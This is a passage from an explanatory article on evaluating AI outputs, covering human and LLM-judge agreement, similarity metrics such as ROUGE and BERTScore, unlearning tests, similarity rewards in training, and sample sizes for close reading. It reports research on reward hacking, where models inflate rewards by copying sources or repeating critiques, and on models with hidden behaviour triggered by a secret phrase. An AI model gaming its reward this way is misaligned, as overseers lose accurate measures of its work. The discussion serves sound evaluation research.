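These figures are low for trained people working from written guidelines. The zero for register means two people almost never marked the same register error. Such errors were fairly rare in the data, which makes a match less likely, but the result is still a serious reason for caution about measuring register distortion this way.

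A clear rule can produce much better agreement. In another set of translations, the instructions told readers to give a score of zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on the scores with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

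By a common convention, an alpha of 0.667 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement between people was above 0.90 for Egyptian Arabic, but below the minimum for nearly all other language pairs. The Egyptian Arabic figure is high partly because a mixture of zeros and much higher scores makes agreement easy once everyone applies the rule. But the rule did turn a vague question about voice into one that people could answer consistently.

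The models received the same rule but did not apply it. They gave the translations high scores for accuracy, so their agreement with people was below zero. A hospital that relied on them to check a leaflet for Egyptian readers would have approved a leaflet in the wrong variety of Arabic.

On major errors and mistranslations, the best models came close to the level of agreement between people. They did much worse on minor errors. On omissions, the other three models scored only 0.06 to 0.15, far behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing the best model for each row also makes the models look better than they would in practice, because an evaluator would normally have to pick one. But newer models may well do better, since none of the four is among the strongest of late 2026. The researchers also turned off reasoning in two of the four and limited it in a third.

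Kasner and colleagues found that models could match paid crowdworkers at marking errors in short reports written from data, such as weather forecasts. But when the researchers checked samples of the marks, they judged only 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks fully correct. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models' sample included a second, harder task. Still, the crowdworkers' figure shows that human marks can't be assumed correct, even when the people making them have passed a qualification test.

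### Readers miss errors too

Low agreement can mean that readers interpret the rules differently, but it can also mean that each of them misses errors the other finds. Suppose two readers never mark anything by mistake, and each independently finds a share *p* of the errors. They will have *p*² of the errors in common, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{p + p} = p$$

On these assumptions, an F1 of 0.51 means each reader finds about half of the errors. Two readers together find 1 − 0.49², or 76%. A third reader would raise this to 88%.

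This is a strong reason to use more than one reader, but the calculation overestimates how much extra readers add. Some errors are hard for everyone to notice, so readers tend to miss the same ones. Real readers also mark things that aren't errors, which lowers F1 even when nobody misses an error.

Planting errors in outputs measures more directly how often reviewers miss them. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the physicians missed about two thirds of them on average. They were answering messages in a simulated inbox without a close-reading procedure, so the result is mainly a warning about ordinary review. A list of required facts should help because it gives the reader something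 definite to look for. An evaluator can test whether it does by planting a few errors among the real outputs.

If each physician independently caught a third of the errors, two together would still catch only 56%, so adding readers is a poor substitute for giving them a better procedure.

### Cost, and help from models

Close reading is slow and expensive. Saakyan and colleagues paid about $100 for every ten passages, which took a writer two to three hours, or roughly $10 and 12 to 18 minutes per passage. Three writers read each passage in the main study. Subbiah and colleagues note that reading a story and thoroughly evaluating one summary can take more than an hour.

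In the study by Kasner and colleagues, crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 outputs, while the model o3-mini cost $3.60. That saving doesn't help if the model misses the failures that matter. A cheaper procedure can also cost more overall if someone has to check twice as many false alarms.

Letting people correct a model's marks is a promising compromise. Almaghout and colleagues cite two studies of this approach. In one, readers with AI help marked 1.6 errors per passage instead of 0.5, and skipping passages that the AI classified as error-free cut costs by 24%. In the other, revising a model's marks revealed errors that readers had missed and saved up to 12% of their time.

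More marks from a model don't necessarily mean more real errors, and skipping unmarked passages is risky when the model tends to overlook omissions. Readers who see the model's marks first may also defer to them. Having people finish their own reading first reduces that risk but loses most of the time saved. Models can also help find problems in the human readings. For Hindi and Thai translations, two rounds of human scores agreed at around chance level or worse, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. That difference doesn't prove which round was right, but an evaluator can use it to decide where to read again.

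## When should an alignment evaluation add close reading?

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what people intend, tells them the truth and avoids harming them. Similarity between two texts does not measure any of these. But researchers often have a text that represents the right or wrong behaviour, such as the lesson that people in one country drew from a story, or a fact that a model should have forgotten. A similarity score is an easy way to compare the model's output with that text. Some developers also train models to raise the score.

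### Cultural alignment and the average answer

A culturally aligned model reflects the values and interpretations of the people it serves. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested models for this alignment using the morals of stories. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into the languages of all 14 countries. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story. Seven models did the same after being prompted to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country.

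The researchers then compared the morals using embeddings from three encoders.

| Two morals for the same story | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| A person and Gemini 2.5 Flash, same language | 0.47 |
| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, different languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, different languages | 0.68 |

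A bland answer can produce the pattern in the first three rows, so those rows alone don't show that the models represent each culture better than its own members do. Suppose each person's embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part of length *a* and a personal part at right angles to the shared part and to everyone else's personal part. The cosine between two people is then *a*². A model whose embedding contains only the shared part has a cosine of *a* with everyone. If *a*² is 0.43, *a* is 0.66, so one generic moral would be closer to every person than people are to each other. Wu and Piper similarly suggest that the larger models approximate a "centroid" of human answers.

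An evaluation gives a false pass when a model offers readers in Egypt, Hungary and Korea the same safe lesson and still scores above the human baseline. For one Dutch story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contain the word "justice". Sentences with different meanings can also score high. "One must make sacrifices for others" and "Those who make sacrifices have obligations" had a cosine similarity of 0.88 in their original languages.

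The last three rows are weaker evidence of cultural flattening than they seem. People's morals differed almost as much within a language as between languages, so most of the variation was between individuals. Fourteen answers from one model are more like fourteen answers from one person imitating foreigners, so we'd expect them to be alike. A fairer test would check whether a model's answers differ more between languages than within one.

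Reading the morals one at a time wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In a survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals even to those written by people from their own culture. The repetition is visible only when comparing answers across languages, and here a similarity score revealed it. Reading is still necessary to find out which lessons have disappeared. Wu and Piper acknowledge that nobody validated the similarity scores against human judgement on these morals.

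### Describing a model's hidden behaviour

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how further training had changed them. Each test model had a hidden interest, such as basketball, that appeared only after a secret phrase. An LLM judge rated how closely the model's description matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. The researchers then rescored the descriptions using embedding similarity, converted to the same scale.

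The new method scored higher than the simpler alternatives on both measures for all five models. This is a fair use of a similarity score because the differences were very large. On one model, the judge's average score was 4.76 for the new method and 1.38 for guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions.

The measures disagreed much more about some individual topics:

| Guess | True topic | LLM judge | Embedding score |
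|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| science | Unfalsifiable Claim | 4 | 1.72 |
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Mass gatherings | Mass | 1 | 3.03 |

Goel and colleagues picked these examples from the largest disagreements between the embedding and the judge. They conclude that embeddings tend to reward shared words, while the judge is better at recognising the same concept in different words. The Pythia example supports this, since Pythia is the title of the priestess at Delphi. But "science" is a poor description of an unfalsifiable claim, so the embedding's low score seems more sensible than the judge's 4.

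Individual errors matter more in an audit, which aims to find out what a particular model has learned. In a second test, models described news stories from their training. One story's true headline was about a coalition that got armed officers removed from school campuses, but the model wrote that the coalition got school uniforms removed. That description has a ROUGE-1 of 0.71 with the headline. Another model's description of a dragon boat race has a ROUGE-1 of only 0.50, although the judge gave it full marks, so an auditor who relied on ROUGE would trust the wrong description more.

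### Has the model forgotten?

In unlearning, developers try to remove particular knowledge, such as personal data, from a model without damaging the rest. A common test is to ask the model about the removed facts and use ROUGE to compare its answers with the correct ones. A low score counts as success, so a false pass is a low-scoring answer that still gives the information away. Researchers still use this test. For example, *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) reports ROUGE-L on two standard benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE.

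*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the reference "The capital of France is Paris". The last column below shows the results of repeating the paper's calculation after removing punctuation and capital letters.

| Answer | Published ROUGE-L | Without punctuation and capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | 0.50 |
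| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The 0.17 is partly due to the software treating "France," and "France" as different words. But the false answer still scores highest after this is corrected. In an unlearning test scored with ROUGE, "Marseille" would be the strongest evidence that the model retains the fact.

Private information can be a small part of an answer. *ReLearn* (2025) includes a question about how fans can contact an author, Priya Gupta. Suppose the reference is "Fans can contact Priya Gupta by email at", followed by the address. An output that contains only the address matches one of the reference's nine words, a recall of 0.11. "Fans can contact Priya Gupta by post" reveals nothing private but matches six words, a recall of 0.67. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a real case in which ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 after unlearning, although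 the answers still contained private content.

A model that can no longer write coherent answers can also pass an unlearning evaluation. *ReLearn* shows one that answered a question about Priya Gupta with "at at." The answer leaks nothing, but unlearning should leave the model able to respond coherently.

Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with an LLM judge. They also asked each question in ten wordings, with and without unrelated questions and answers in front, and counted a fact as remembered if any version drew it out. These are their results for four unlearning methods on questions about famous people:

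| Method | ROUGE × 100 | Judge: % correct, original question | Judge: % correct in any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAscent | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |

The ROUGE column measures overlap and the others measure correct answers, so we can't compare them exactly, but most of the false reassurance seems to have come from asking each question only once. ROUGE ranked these four methods in the same order as the strictest test. Close reading of GradDiff's answers to the original questions wouldn't have helped, because according to the judge none of them contained the forgotten facts, so the evaluators needed to improve the questions before adding close reading.

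Six people checked 360 of the judge's verdicts on another dataset, and all six gave the same answer on 96.7% of them. They saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.

ROUGE suits one kind of unlearning test well. To find out whether a model still recites a forgotten text, MUSE gives it the beginning of a passage and compares its continuation with the real one. *Replay What Matters* (2026) gives the formula, which amounts to

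$$\text{verbatim memory} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{ROUGE-L}\big(\text{model's continuation}_i,\ \text{true continuation}_i\big)$$

When an evaluator wants to detect shared wording, a high ROUGE score is good evidence of copying. The average could hide a few passages that the model recites perfectly, so the evaluator should look at the highest scores too. ROUGE can also save effort before the main evaluation. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses it as a guide when choosing training settings, and adds tests with an LLM judge and reworded questions for its main evaluation.

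### When the score is also the target

Developers can use a similarity score as a reward. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several outputs for each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The strength of the push depends on each output's advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation in the group}}$$

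Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If four outputs have BERTScores of 0.900, 0.902, 0.904 and 0.906, the best has an advantage of 1.34, the same as with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A negligible difference in wording can therefore change the model as much as a large difference in quality.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used different rewards to train two small models to answer open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5.

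| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Imitating the references directly | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Both similarity rewards made the models worse. The last row suggests that the references were partly responsible. They included Reddit posts and answers from an older OpenAI model, and the starting models apparently already wrote better than that, as judged by GPT-4. But the choice of metric also mattered, because PrefBERT, a small scoring model that the researchers trained on quality ratings, used the same references and improved the results.

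In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. When they used BLEU as the reward, the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a learned reward model. BERTScore worked about as well as BLEU. Their starting models had little or no training in following instructions, which probably explains much of the difference, because a model that can't yet give an organised answer can improve a lot by becoming more similar to a decent one.

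Two annotators, both authors on the paper, also compared 120 pairs of outputs. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so the second annotator may well have preferred the other model more often.

Other evidence also favours similarity rewards. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), LLM judges preferred explanations from a model trained on embedding similarity to those from a model trained on ROUGE, by a margin that implies a win rate of about 57%. The two models' accuracy was almost identical, at 0.581 and 0.580. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), moving from word overlap to semantic metrics greatly reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

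*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward was recall, the model learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell while its reward rose. When the reward was F1, the model eventually began repeating the same critique. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models exploited rewards for faithfulness by copying the source, and that common defences only moved the problem elsewhere.

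Developers still train models on these scores. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore F1 as one of its rewards. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a more careful design to train a model to write consensus statements despite malicious instructions in its input. Its similarity reward corrects for resemblance to the average of 3,000 ordinary statements, so generic text should earn less. A separate reward checks whether the statement's position matches the majority's view, since a single word could reverse that position.

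### Conditions for adding close reading

An evaluator shouldn't rely on a similarity score alone if any of these five conditions holds:

1. A small edit can turn a good output into a failure. To find out, make the edit and rescore the text.
2. Failures are rare but costly. One reversed dose in 500 outputs barely changes an average.
3. The property is one that the encoder is meant to ignore. An encoder trained for meaning should score a polite refusal and a rude one alike.
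4. The harm falls on people whose usage the reference lacks. If every reference is in American English, a model can raise its score by erasing Nigerian English.
5. Someone has used the score to train the model or select its outputs. The score may then have risen for reasons that have nothing to do with quality.

Automated search is sometimes a better remedy for the first condition than close reading. If the only danger is that one email address leaks, software can find it more reliably than a person can. Close reading is most useful when the failure could take many forms, or when recognizing a failure requires knowing what the text is for.

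A score can be enough when the evaluation is meant to measure shared wording, as in the recitation test. It can also be enough for choosing between systems that differ greatly, if there are many outputs, none of the five conditions applies and people have checked the ranking on a sample. Scores also suit early experiments, where a wrong choice does little harm and a later test can correct it. A developer who uses ROUGE to discard the worst 20 of 30 training settings doesn't need a panel of readers, but does need more evidence before telling a hospital that the final model is safe.

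### How many outputs to read

Suppose that a share *p* of outputs are failures. The chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 outputs and no failures, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. With one failure, it rises to about 1.6%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 outputs with no failures, so reading a random sample can't establish that a very rare disaster won't happen. Evaluators need tests that deliberately try to cause it.

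The calculation assumes readers notice every failure. If they catch half, the limit doubles to 2%. If they miss two thirds, as the physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages did, it triples to 3%. The outputs must also come from the kind of use the evaluation is about. Three hundred answers to the same ten prompts provide much less information than answers to 300 different prompts.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) offers a modest example of close reading. Two of the researchers read 200 random summaries from their trained models and found no excessive repetition of the topic words that earned a reward. If they would have noticed even one affected summary, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. They were checking for only one known way to game the reward, so the result is weaker evidence about others.

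Reading only the lowest scorers can't find false passes, however many outputs people read. Suppose a threshold accepts 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, and 2% of those are wrong, while 30% of the 1,000 rejected outputs are wrong. Someone who reads 300 rejected outputs will find about 90 failures and none of the 180 false passes. A random 300 from the accepted outputs would contain about six false passes, and the chance of it containing none is only 0.2%. (In an unlearning test, the accepted outputs are the ones with low scores.)

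It makes sense to read some of each, but the failure rates need weighting. With *N* outputs in total, let group *g* contain *N*₍g₎ of them, and let readers find *x*₍g₎ failures in a sample of *n*₍g₎. The overall failure rate is then

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N} \times \frac{x_g}{n_g}$$

Suppose readers find four failures in 200 accepted outputs and 30 in 100 rejected ones. Combining the two samples gives a failure rate of 34 out of 300, or 11.3%. The correct estimate in this example weights each group's failure rate by its share of all outputs, 90% accepted and 10% rejected, which gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 4.8%.

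Small groups need their own samples. About 6% of the texts that Navneet and colleagues collected were in Nigerian English, so a random sample of 300 would include about 18. Even if none of the 18 failed, the failure rate for Nigerian writers could be as high as 15%.

### Cost, delay and volume

Reading 300 outputs closely, twice each, would cost about $6,000 and take 150 hours at the rates in the study of professional writers, which were roughly $10 and 15 minutes for a 400-word passage. That is a lot for a student comparing two summarisation models, but little for a company about to release a model to millions of people. Several readers can work in parallel, so the work can take days instead of weeks.

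The objection is much stronger during training. Chang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts with eight outputs each. Reading all 40,000 outputs at 15 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, so close reading can't replace an automatic reward at that scale. Computing BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than running even their learned reward model. But people can read a sample of outputs from a few saved versions of the model, especially when the reward rises sharply or another measure falls, and again before release.

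An LLM judge should often do the first pass of reading, since it can cover every output and follow the same written procedure. But judges can miss the same errors, such as omissions in clinical notes, so people need to read a random sample of the outputs the judge accepted. These readers need testing too, for instance with planted errors.

Tools can make close reading quicker. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to help people search, summarise and group transcripts, the records of what an AI agent said and did. This is particularly useful when a transcript runs to hundreds of pages and the important step is somewhere in the middle, because the reader can go straight to a suspicious passage and judge it in context.

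A search still depends on someone knowing what to ask for, and the model doing the searching can miss things. Suppose a tool flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, and people confirm 150 failures among them. If they then read a random 300 of the other 9,800 and find nothing wrong, up to about 97 of the unflagged transcripts could still be failures. Without that random sample, they would have no estimate of how many failures the tool missed.

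A team that can't do 300 readings can still do 60. If all 60 find no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%, and the team should publish that limit next to the average similarity score.
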